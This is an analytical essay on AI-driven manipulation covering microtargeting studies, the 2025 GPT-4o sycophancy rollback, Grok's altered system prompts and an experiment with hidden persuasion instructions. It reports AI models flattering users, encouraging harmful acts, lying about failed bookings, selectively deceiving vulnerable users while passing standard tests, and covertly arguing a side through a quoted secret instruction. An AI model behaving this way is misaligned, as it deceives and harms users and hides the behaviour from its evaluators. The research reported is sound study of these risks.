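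Tappin's team had to choose from finished videos, but a language model can write a new message for each reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each participant and had it argue for a position on one of four policies. The tailored messages raised agreement by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Giving the model more facts about a participant did not make its messages more persuasive either.

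Hackenburg and Margetts tested only one model, the most powerful publicly available at the time but now several generations old. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with critics who warned against reading too much into the result, and said they expected later experiments to find some advantage from personalisation. The following year, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reported that several kinds of AI persuasion shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one.

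The research closest to Cambridge Analytica's idea tests messages whose style matches the reader's personality. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024) found that matched messages had a small but consistent advantage across four studies, and estimated by simulation that tailoring would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. The estimate is based on how persuasive people said an advertisement was, which is weak evidence about how they would vote.

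If such a message works only because readers don't know it is tailored, as the hidden-influence account suggests, then telling them should remove its advantage. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* by adding pop-up warnings to personality-tailored advertisements. In three studies, the warnings did not remove the advantage. A tailored message can evidently work on people who know it is tailored, much as Irving's guilt trip worked on Tonya.

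### Small chances across a large population

Claire Benn and Seth Lazar accept that targeted advertising has little effect on most individuals, and they object to it anyway. Their argument about stochastic manipulation runs as follows:

1. Influence is manipulative if it changes what people do by undermining their ability to choose in line with their own goals, for instance by preying on emotions or biases. It need not be hidden.
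2. Such influence wrongs people by interfering with their autonomy and by treating them as inferiors.
3. The wrong is more serious when the influence is likely to succeed and when it leads people to a much worse choice. Political advertisements rarely change anyone's vote, and a single vote almost never affects which government the voter gets. Each individual is therefore only slightly wronged.
4. A small chance of changing each person can still add up to a large change in what the group does.
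5. Whoever can produce such changes has power over the whole population, and the population has no adequate way to check it. This power is objectionable even if no individual has much to complain about.

Suppose a campaign sends a misleading advertisement to 20 million people, and the advertisement has a 0.5 per cent chance of changing each person's vote. It will change about 20,000,000 × 0.005 = 100,000 votes. If people respond independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 20,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.995, or about 315, so the true number will almost certainly lie between 99,000 and 101,000. The campaign can therefore predict the total to within about one per cent without knowing which people will change their votes.

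Nobody can identify afterwards the 100,000 people whose minds the advertisement changed. A good experiment might show that 48.5 per cent of those who saw it voted for the candidate, compared with 48 per cent of those who did not see it. But nobody can observe how someone who saw the advertisement would have voted otherwise, so the voters it persuaded look the same as those who would have voted for the candidate anyway.

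Euronews put the deciding margin in 2016 at roughly 80,000 votes across three states, so 100,000 votes could decide a presidential election if enough of them were in closely contested states. The assumed effect, 5 votes per 1,000 people, is well within the range that Allcott and colleagues could not rule out. One of the largest experiments on political advertising could therefore fail to detect an effect large enough to decide an election.

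### The swindler and the spammer

Benn and Lazar use a hypothetical case to defend the claim that each voter is only slightly wronged. A manipulator uses a method on Bea that nearly always works, and it does. He also targets 200 other people with a method that rarely works, and it succeeds only with Carl. If he wronged Carl as seriously as Bea, he must have wronged the other 199 almost as seriously too, since he did the same thing to them and only luck spared them. Benn and Lazar find that absurd, and conclude that Carl has a weaker complaint than Bea.

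A swindler who tries to sell worthless shares to ten pensioners, and succeeds with nine, seems to fit the argument. Each pensioner had a 90 per cent chance of being deceived, 180 times the chance in the advertising example. The nine victims know who they are, and each has a serious complaint. The advertising campaign changed over 11,000 times as many decisions, but it is hard to find one voter with a comparable complaint.

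The comparison looks different if the swindler emails 20 million people and one in 200 sends him their savings. A pensioner who loses everything this way has about as strong a complaint as one who loses everything to a salesman at the door, even though most people deleted the email. The weak step in Benn and Lazar's argument is the claim that luck makes little difference to how seriously someone is wronged, since the unlucky pensioner lost her savings and the people who deleted the email lost nothing.

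Benn and Lazar could answer that the odds affect only the manipulator's disrespect, not the damage to the victim's autonomy. But the spammer would happily have robbed all 20 million people, so he hardly respects them more than the man at the door respects his ten targets. Kate Smith likewise wanted every listener to buy a bond, although she knew most would not.

Benn and Lazar are probably still right about voters, because each voter has little at stake rather than because an advertisement is unlikely to change her vote. A person whose vote changes because of a misleading advertisement personally loses almost nothing. The electorate's loss may be considerable, but no single voter can show that she was the one manipulated.

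### Honest campaigns add up too

In the library campaign, the council's figures persuaded 100 people out of 10,000. At the same rate, they would persuade 200,000 out of 20 million, twice as many as the misleading advertisement in the example. Yet the figures are accurate, and anyone can inspect and reject them. If persuading many people were enough to make influence manipulative, every successful public health campaign would be manipulative.

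Besides pointing to the total effect, Benn and Lazar say that stochastic manipulation exploits weaknesses in how groups make decisions, just as ordinary manipulation exploits weaknesses in how individuals do. Checking whether the library tax is temporary might take each voter 20 minutes, and one vote is so unlikely to decide the outcome that few will bother. The misleading message would fail if a handful of voters checked and told everybody else, so the campaign benefits when voters do not organise to do this.

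That explains why the message is hard to resist, but the message was already manipulative because it gave people a false belief. The honest campaign benefits from the same inertia, because nobody would have needed to send voters the council's figures if they had looked them up themselves. Exploiting poor coordination makes influence manipulative only in special cases, such as when a set of accurate messages misleads because its readers cannot compare them.

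Benn and Lazar's stronger objection is that a few people have the power to influence whole populations, while only the technology companies know how well this works. They add that even ineffective targeting can damage trust if citizens believe it is controlling their neighbours. Evidence from campaigns' own testing supports the concern about power. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments on 617 advertisements from American campaigns in 2018 and 2020. It was difficult to predict which advertisements would persuade, so testing helped, but mainly for campaigns that could afford to show the most persuasive ones to large audiences.

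Power of this kind can be objectionable even when it isn't used to manipulate anyone. For example, a social network could remind people to vote, but only in districts that favour the party its owner prefers. The reminders would be true and useful, and they wouldn't mislead or pressure anyone. The owner would still have tilted the election without anyone's permission. People might say that he manipulated the election, but it would be odd to say that he manipulated the voters he reminded.

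*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) offers a way to resist this conclusion. Klenk distinguishes manipulating from being manipulated, and proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. The influencer's intentions and abilities then matter less than what happened to the person influenced. If unaccountable power over an electorate is an injustice, and it explains why a woman in a favoured district voted, perhaps her vote was manipulated. Klenk allows that a manipulated belief can be true, since Othello could still complain about Iago's scheming if Desdemona had been unfaithful.

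But Othello's complaint would be about how Iago treated him. The owner of the network treated the woman well. He was unfair to the voters in other districts because he left them out, but he did not manipulate them either, since he sent them nothing. "Abuse of power" describes what he did more clearly, and "manipulation" is better kept for cases where something is wrong with the influence itself. A law against misleading advertisements would do nothing about his reminders. Requiring platforms to disclose who received which political messages would at least let the people he left out discover what he had done.

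## The 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Under the intent condition, nothing counts as manipulation unless some agent means to influence the target. Kate Smith meant to sell bonds and Cambridge Analytica meant to win votes, so both met the condition. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people, agreed with their bad ideas and encouraged them to act on impulse. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, called this manipulation. Yet nobody at the company seems to have wanted this behavior, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.

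The usual name for the fault is sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines it as a pattern in which an AI model single-mindedly pursues human approval, often with overly flattering or agreeable replies.

### How ratings turned into flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its chatbots. OpenAI starts with a general language model and trains it on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

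The April update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose Tonya tells ChatGPT that she is going to quit her job and open a candle shop. A careful reply points out that her savings would last four months, and a flattering one calls the plan inspired. The careful reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the ratings count for a fifth as much as the main signal, the careful reply has the higher total, 0.90 to 0.88. If they count for half as much, the flattering reply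 has the higher total, 1.15 to 1.05. Changing one weight can therefore favour flattery even if nobody decided to.

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. According to the company, the new model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced their negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

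By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally don't see. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That figure indicates the update's possible reach, not how many people talked to the updated model.

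The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before its release, but none of the evaluations the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because such trials track ratings, preferences and usage, and a model that has learned to please the people who rate it will look better in their ratings.

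### Learning from engagement

Recommender systems, which choose the next video or post for each user, were learning from people's reactions long before chatbots did. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) lists some of the data that Facebook has used for this, including clicks, cursor movements and time spent reading a post. Training rewards the system when users stay longer or click on more advertisements, whether or not they have a good reason to.

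Such a system might steer someone into a long video series because people who have watched six episodes feel they have put in too much time to stop. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use an example like this in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, and think it plausible that recommender systems helped to spread angry posts and clickbait in a similar way. The evidence is indirect because outsiders can rarely examine these systems, and a company that proved its own system manipulative would harm its reputation by saying so.

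Carroll and colleagues also describe the incentive more exactly, with diagrams of cause and effect. A system has an incentive to change someone's state of mind if a path runs from its action, through that state of mind, to its reward. For example, a recommendation can affect a viewer's mood, which can affect how long she watches. The system may never discover this path, but it has more chances to do so if its reward depends on what happens over weeks instead of minutes.

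That complicates one of OpenAI's remedies, which was to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should discourage flattery that people regret a week later, but someone who depends on ChatGPT for reassurance could remain satisfied for years. Carroll and colleagues had already warned that when recommender systems switch to long-term measures, any manipulation they learn will probably be harder to detect.

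### Learning whom to mislead

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its accounts cannot show how much the ratings alone contributed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had isolated the effect of such ratings about five months earlier. They took a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users, in four kinds of conversation:

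- Users confided that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or turn to violence. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of it.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. The model learned to leave out the risks.
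- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

Before this training the model had behaved well in nearly every case. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having only 2 per cent of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2 per cent and sound advice to everyone else. It identified the susceptible users from background details that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the result held even without a direct statement that they were gullible. Two per cent of 500 million people would be 10 million, but nearly all the conversations in a random sample would look fine. Standard tests for sycophancy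 and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped lying about its success and more often tried to discourage users from taking the trip, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

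The researchers set up the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiments show what training does if some people reward such advice, but not how many people would. The experiments used fairly small models, although the harmful behaviour also appeared in a larger one with 27 billion parameters. OpenAI's experience suggests that real users' ratings can push a model in the same direction, at least towards flattery.

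If a salesman is honest with careful customers and lies to trusting ones, that is strong evidence that he means to deceive. The model in the experiment behaved in much the same way, although nobody had told it to look for trusting people.

### Tracing the intention to the company

One way to keep the intent condition is to attribute any manipulation to the people behind a machine rather than to the machine. This is easy to accept when a company instructs its chatbot to push a particular view. OpenAI gave no such instruction, but it chose to reward the model for thumbs-up ratings, and it wanted users to like the result. Smith's intention covered whoever was listening, so OpenAI's could cover whoever opened ChatGPT.

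The trouble is that OpenAI wanted Tonya to like its replies, which is different from wanting her to overrate her candle shop. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) summarises an argument by the philosopher Jessica Pepp and three colleagues about a similar case, an imaginary engineer at Instagram. The engineer builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that will interest them, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up showing everyone propaganda for an insurrection, followed by advertisements for guns, because people who hate the propaganda find it as hard to look away from as people who like it do. The engineer wanted to interest viewers and had no idea this would happen.

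Graff adds that a company can do something that nobody in it intended. One team might add a reward signal, another might change the memory feature, and a third might approve the test results, without any of them foreseeing the combined effect. Outsiders also cannot easily infer a company's intention from its public statements, because companies control those carefully. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's two explanations of the update, which are the main evidence that the flattery was unintended.

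Defenders of this approach can require less than a full intention. Marcia Baron, whose view Carroll and colleagues describe, holds that a manipulator need only aim at some result and be reckless about how to achieve it. On her view, the volunteer in the library campaign would be a manipulator if he knew that the system might settle on a misleading message and didn't care.

Recklessness requires some awareness of the risk, and it is unclear how much OpenAI had. The company had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its testers had complained about the model's tone and style without naming sycophancy, so releasing the update looks more negligent than reckless. If OpenAI had seen the results on Sunday and kept the model running because people used it more, it would have been choosing to flatter them. Under Baron's version, a company that knowingly repeats the mistake can therefore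 count as manipulative, but probably nobody manipulated the people who used ChatGPT that first weekend. Those people would have received the same replies whatever the company knew, so it seems odd that its knowledge should determine whether they were manipulated.

### Giving the system a functional intent

The intention may have belonged to the model. Carroll and colleagues define intent in a way that doesn't require a mind. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not excuse its designers. They use it to separate deliberate patterns from accidents, such as when a system misleads someone once while trying out actions at random.

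Henry Ashton, one of the co-authors, has suggested four tests for whether a system intends a result:

1. It could have done something else.
2. It can observe whether the result occurs.
3. It foresees that its action will cause the result.
4. The result benefits it.

The model that lied about bookings could have reported the error and could read the user's response, and training had rewarded it when the user was pleased. Foresight is much harder to establish, because an investigator cannot simply look up a language model's expectations.

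Williams and colleagues had a model trained on the therapy-style conversations write out its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it quite often expressed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. This would be evidence of an intention to manipulate if taken literally, but earlier research had found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer. The model in this experiment also sometimes misread plain facts about a user to defend the advice that training had rewarded. We would call this rationalising if a person did it, and we would not rely on that person's explanation of their motives either.

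Researchers could also change the consequences of flattery and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If they trained a second copy of the model with users who disliked flattery, it would presumably learn to be blunt. That would show that the training adapts to its rewards, but the finished model might only be repeating a habit, much as some orchids attract male wasps by resembling females without having planned to. A better experiment would change the consequences within a conversation, for instance by telling the model that this user approves only of harsh criticism. If the flattery stopped, that would be some evidence that the model was using it to win approval. It wouldn't show that the model foresaw leaving anyone with a false belief.

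So researchers can measure parts of functional intent, such as whether a behaviour is systematic and whether it responds to incentives, but they have no agreed way to establish the planning that the definition requires. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but reply that a definition without intent would include harmful accidents. Comparing a model's behaviour before and after training is a simpler way to exclude accidents. If a model lies about bookings far more often after training on users' ratings than before, the lies are not random, whether or not the model plans them.

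### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's indifference account does not require an intention to manipulate. In its earlier version, someone acts manipulatively if he tries to get another person to do, think or feel something and disregards whether his method reveals any reasons she has for it. That version still requires someone who is trying to have an effect. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) instead requires something whose function is to have an effect. On this version, YouTube's "watch next" feature counts as manipulative because its function is to keep people watching, whatever its designers intended, and it does not select videos in order to show viewers why those videos are worth their time.

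Klenk's account fits the new signal in the April update well, because a thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply but not why. It fits the whole model less well, because OpenAI also rewarded correct and helpful answers, so reasons partly explained the replies. Klenk holds that an action either is manipulative or isn't, but when several signals shape a model, its indifference looks more like a matter of degree.

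Indifference can harm Tonya even when the praise she gets is deserved. Suppose half of all plans like hers are sound. If a chatbot praises 95 per cent of the sound plans and 20 per cent of the unsound ones, its praise should raise her confidence from 50 to about 83 per cent. If it still praises 95 per cent of the sound plans but also 90 per cent of the unsound ones, her confidence should rise only to about 51 per cent. The praise sounds the same to her in both cases, but in the second it is almost no evidence that her plan is sound.

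The account seems to cover too much. Comedians use whatever gets a laugh, perfume companies use whatever sells perfume, and job applicants wear whatever makes a good impression. Klenk accepts that a great many sales would count as manipulative, and answers that manipulative influence is not always wrong. That answer is consistent, but if "manipulation" covers both a joke and emotional blackmail, we need a second theory to identify which cases to worry about.

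A better reply for entertainment is that Klenk accepts that people have reasons for their feelings as well as their beliefs. A funny joke gives the audience a reason to laugh, so a comedian who keeps the jokes that people find funny is responding to reasons. The same reply covers most songs and films that people choose because they enjoy them, but not a countdown that starts the next episode before the viewer has decided whether to watch it.

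Advertising is a harder case. A shop that advertises its lower prices because customers would want to know about them is not indifferent to their reasons. But if the shop tests that advertisement against a picture of a puppy and runs whichever sells more, it acts manipulatively on Klenk's account, even if the prices win. The system in the library campaign would likewise have acted manipulatively if it had sent everybody the council's accurate figures because they persuaded the most people.

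The voters would have received good reasons and could have checked them, so it is hard to accept that they were manipulated. It is more plausible that the system acted manipulatively, since it would have sent them a lie if a lie had worked better. The indifference account concerns only acting manipulatively, so it is best read as a criticism of how a system chooses its messages. Whether a particular person was manipulated is a separate question that depends on what she received.

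Pepp and colleagues offer a test for that second question that also doesn't require intent. A behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people by bypassing their rational decision-making, and if this tendency is part of the reason the behaviour occurs. They illustrate the second condition with Daniel, a recovering drinker who feels an overwhelming desire to drink when he sees a stranger resembling his former partner. The stranger's appearance bypasses Daniel's judgement, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him, because the effect on Daniel is no part of why the stranger looks that way. ChatGPT's flattery meets both conditions, since it appealed to people's vanity and became more common because it did. Accurate figures about a library tax don't meet the first condition, regardless of how the system selected them.

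The test can be applied to patterns in a model's replies even if, as Graff objects, nobody can usually explain why a complex neural network produced a particular output. Researchers can train a model with and without users' ratings and compare how often each version flatters or deceives people. Williams and colleagues did something close to this when they compared models before and after training. Their results support the claim that the lies were there because they pleased users, though they cannot explain any one lie.

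### Damage to autonomy

Graff prefers to assess online influence without appealing to manipulation. On this view, such influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained from it. Graff compares this to a housing company whose neglected building collapses on its tenants, where the company is to blame whatever it intended. Similarly, a landlord who exposes tenants to asbestos has wronged them even if nobody can prove that the asbestos caused a particular cancer.

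Autonomy here requires that people can act on good reasons and that their decisions fit reasonably well with their own commitments and plans. In Graff's example, Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. A social network detects that she feels insecure at night after seeing photos of her friends at parties, and shows her an advertisement for concert tickets. Going to a concert is a good way to spend an evening. But if this happens week after week, she will never learn French, and she will no longer be spending her evenings as she had decided to.

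Graff writes about social media, but both parts apply to the ChatGPT update. If Tonya quits her job because a chatbot called her plan inspired, she has acted on something that only looked like a reason. If she was angry with her manager that night and the chatbot urged her to resign at once, it may have helped a passing mood override her concern for her career.

Sven Nyholm and others have debated whether machines can manipulate at all, a question Graff's approach avoids. Nys and Engelen object instead that such accounts assume people would otherwise have decided rationally. Tonya might have quit anyway, after a bad night's sleep or a conversation with an indulgent friend. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees and that the account only requires the technology to add a substantial risk to those already present. This seems reasonable for ChatGPT, because an indulgent friend advises a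 limited number of people, most of whom have others to ask, whereas one update changes the advice given to everyone who uses the service.

The approach works less well for explaining what was distinctive about the flattery. A chatbot that made random mistakes about business rents could also lead Tonya to open a doomed shop, and its maker could be just as negligent. But the chatbot flattered users because flattery worked on them, and it would not make random mistakes for that reason. Pepp and colleagues' test captures this difference. Graff, who takes no position on whether to call such influence manipulation, does not need to capture it. The two views are compatible, since Pepp and colleagues identify the kind of influence and Graff explains why a company should have prevented it.

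The risk was predictable by April 2025. Carroll and colleagues had described the incentive in 2023, and Williams and colleagues had demonstrated it in simulations. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its release process. After the rollback, the company promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over such problems even when users rated the model well. That promise makes sense only if a company can be at fault for influence it did not intend.

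## Grok's inserted claims and an eight-week test of hidden persuasion

The intent condition was hard to apply to the April update because OpenAI never told ChatGPT to flatter people. A company can influence its users much more directly by telling its chatbot what to argue, usually in the system prompt. The provider puts this text at the start of every conversation, and the model processes it together with the user's message before writing each reply.

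Suppose a provider adds one sentence to the system prompt, telling the model to speak well of the library tax whenever it fits. Tonya asks for help with her household budget, and the reply mentions that free books would save her money. Her neighbour asks where she can study in peace and reads that the town may soon have a quiet place. Nobody at the company wrote or read either reply. Merton's team could study Kate Smith's appeal from a transcript, but the only text these two conversations share is the prompt, which neither woman can see.

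### Grok in May 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that people on the social network X can bring into a public thread by mentioning it. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white South Africans. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) describes a user who asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered briefly, then wrote at length about South Africa. Other users got similar replies to questions about a baseball player's salary and a picture of a dog.

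The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's explanation that "an unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 that morning had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said whoever made the change had bypassed its review process, but did not say who it was. The company promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and have a team monitor Grok around the clock. Musk, who is from South Africa and often makes similar claims, had not commented when Platformer wrote.

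Unlike the flattery, this influence was deliberate, since someone edited the prompt so that people who talked to Grok would read a particular claim. That person could not know who those people would be, just as Smith could not know who was listening. If xAI's explanation is true, an employee intended this and the company did not, but the company was at fault for letting one person change what Grok told everybody. Users who objected could still confront only the company.

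xAI had given much the same explanation in February. Fortune (2025) reported that users had found an instruction in the prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". One of the company's founders blamed an employee who had not asked anyone for approval, and xAI reversed the change.

### Later changes to Grok

In July 2025 xAI itself changed the prompt. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the update instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, and to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Within days Grok was calling itself MechaHitler and praising Hitler, and xAI removed the first of these instructions. Presumably nobody at xAI wanted that result. Someone who writes a prompt sets a general direction but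 doesn't choose the sentences, so they intend much less of what users read than Smith intended of what her listeners heard.

Other changes were less obvious. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk* (2025) reports that Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and that the answer became low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under xAI's successive prompts. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) notes that by 11 July the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, but about a third, mostly on social issues, had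 moved to the left, so Musk evidently had real but imprecise control over Grok's politics.

Some of the slant may have arisen without an instruction. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports xAI's explanation for why a new version of Grok looked up Musk's posts when people asked for its opinion. The model had apparently inferred that it should agree with the company or its owner.

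### A hidden instruction about basic income

The May episode was too absurd to work as persuasion. Platformer expected later attempts to be subtler and more relevant to what users had asked. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this subtler approach on consenting participants who knew they might encounter persuasive material.

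The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up to use a chatbot built for the study. It worked much like the commercial ones. It could search the web, it ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, and people could import their preferences from the AI they normally used. For four weeks the researchers paid them to get used to it with tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, and their trust in it rose slightly. The researchers then divided 3,160 active users at random into three groups for eight weeks:

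- Hidden persuasion (1,422 people). The chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.
- No persuasion (1,106 people). The chatbot had no such instruction.
- Open persuasion (632 people). These people used the ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks. In the final survey, they then had one conversation with a chatbot that plainly argued against their view of UBI.

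The secret instruction came under the heading "Private confidential goals". For opponents of UBI, it told the model to be a supporter and "gently guide the conversation toward supporting it". The model was to wait until the conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, then add one or two sentences in favour of UBI. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no opening came. For supporters of UBI, the model got the same instruction in reverse. Irving did something similar when he had three friends mention the old library to Tonya as if by chance.

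Velez and colleagues chose UBI because many Americans have no firm view of it and everyday questions about work and money offer chances to bring it up. An AI company might also have a motive to promote it, as a response to jobs lost to AI.

Even so, the chatbot seldom had a chance to mention UBI. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had seen it do so. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily digest and put suggested questions about the economy on the home page. By the end, 60 per cent of the group had seen at least one mention. UBI came up in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

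### What the two methods achieved

| | Hidden, over eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude to UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift on a yes-or-no question about $1,500 a month | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| Median words about UBI, in conversations that raised it | 54 | 212 |
| Rise in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

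The open conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of hidden argument. The hidden effect is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.069 SD. On the yes-or-no question, the range is from a 1.6-point shift away from the intended answer to a 3.7-point shift towards it. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect.

The figure of 0.034 is an intent-to-treat estimate, which compares everyone who was supposed to get the hidden argument with everyone who was not, including people who never saw UBI mentioned. Leaving those people out would make the comparison unreliable, because people who ask a chatbot about wages and taxes may differ from people who ask it for recipes. The estimate would also be useful to a company that wanted to manipulate its users, because it measures the effect of changing the prompt across all of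 them.

But an intent-to-treat estimate combines how often the argument reached people with how much it moved those it reached. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those additional people, its average effect on them was 0.034 divided by 0.51, which Velez and colleagues put at 0.068 SD. That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The argument's limited reach therefore explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and a factor of about five remains unexplained.

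People with more exposure didn't shift their views any further either. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would find, then compared the third of people with the most predicted openings to the third with the fewest. The first group had more than twice as many persuasive conversations.

Length probably explains part of the remaining gap. A 54-word remark in a conversation about something else is a much weaker argument than a whole conversation in which a chatbot can supply facts and answer objections.

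Timing probably matters too. The survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but someone might have read the hidden remark weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the hidden argument had an estimated effect of 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the open effect. This comparison is only suggestive, because people chose what to talk about. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks later but did not run it, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect would have lasted. If most of it faded within a month, a fair comparison would show a gap between the two methods much smaller than ten to one.

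### Concealment as a handicap

A pilot by the same team suggests that hiding persuasion does not necessarily make it weak. For about a week before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, they secretly instructed the model to argue that social media is good for mental health and never to reveal this aim. Others got a balanced version. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, five times the effect of the hidden argument about UBI. About 0.10 SD remained after three weeks, but the effect was no longer detectable after nine.

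Participants in the pilot did not know about the instruction either, but they were already discussing the subject, so the chatbot could argue at length without seeming odd. In the UBI experiment, it had to wait for an opening and then say little to avoid suspicion, and saying less made it less persuasive.

These findings do not refute the hidden-influence account, which defines manipulation rather than predicting how well it works. They do undermine one common reason for fearing hidden influence most, that people cannot resist what they cannot see. An argument disguised so well that people hardly notice it may also fail to persuade them.

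People could read the sentences about UBI and judge the reasons in them, but they could not see that the instruction made the chatbot argue the same side whatever the merits. Someone who took the remark for the passing thought of an impartial assistant had a false belief about where it came from. The trickery account therefore also counts the remark as manipulation, even if every claim about UBI was true.

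The open conversation changed far more minds, but it did so by giving people reasons, and its purpose would have been obvious to almost everyone. If what the chatbot told them was accurate, it wronged them less than the hidden remarks did. Measuring changes in attitude therefore cannot show which of two methods is more manipulative.

### Suspicious users and outside audits

On average, people who got the hidden argument rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that a company would lose customers by slanting its chatbot.

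The deterrent looks modest to me. The hidden-persuasion group trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, although the researchers were paying everyone to keep using it. The deterrent would be stronger for a company whose chatbot argued more forcefully. The team generated new replies to some participants' opening messages under an instruction to persuade openly, and a model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the restrained replies clearly higher. The kind of training on users' ratings that pushed ChatGPT towards flattery would probably also push a chatbot away from lecturing people about UBI.

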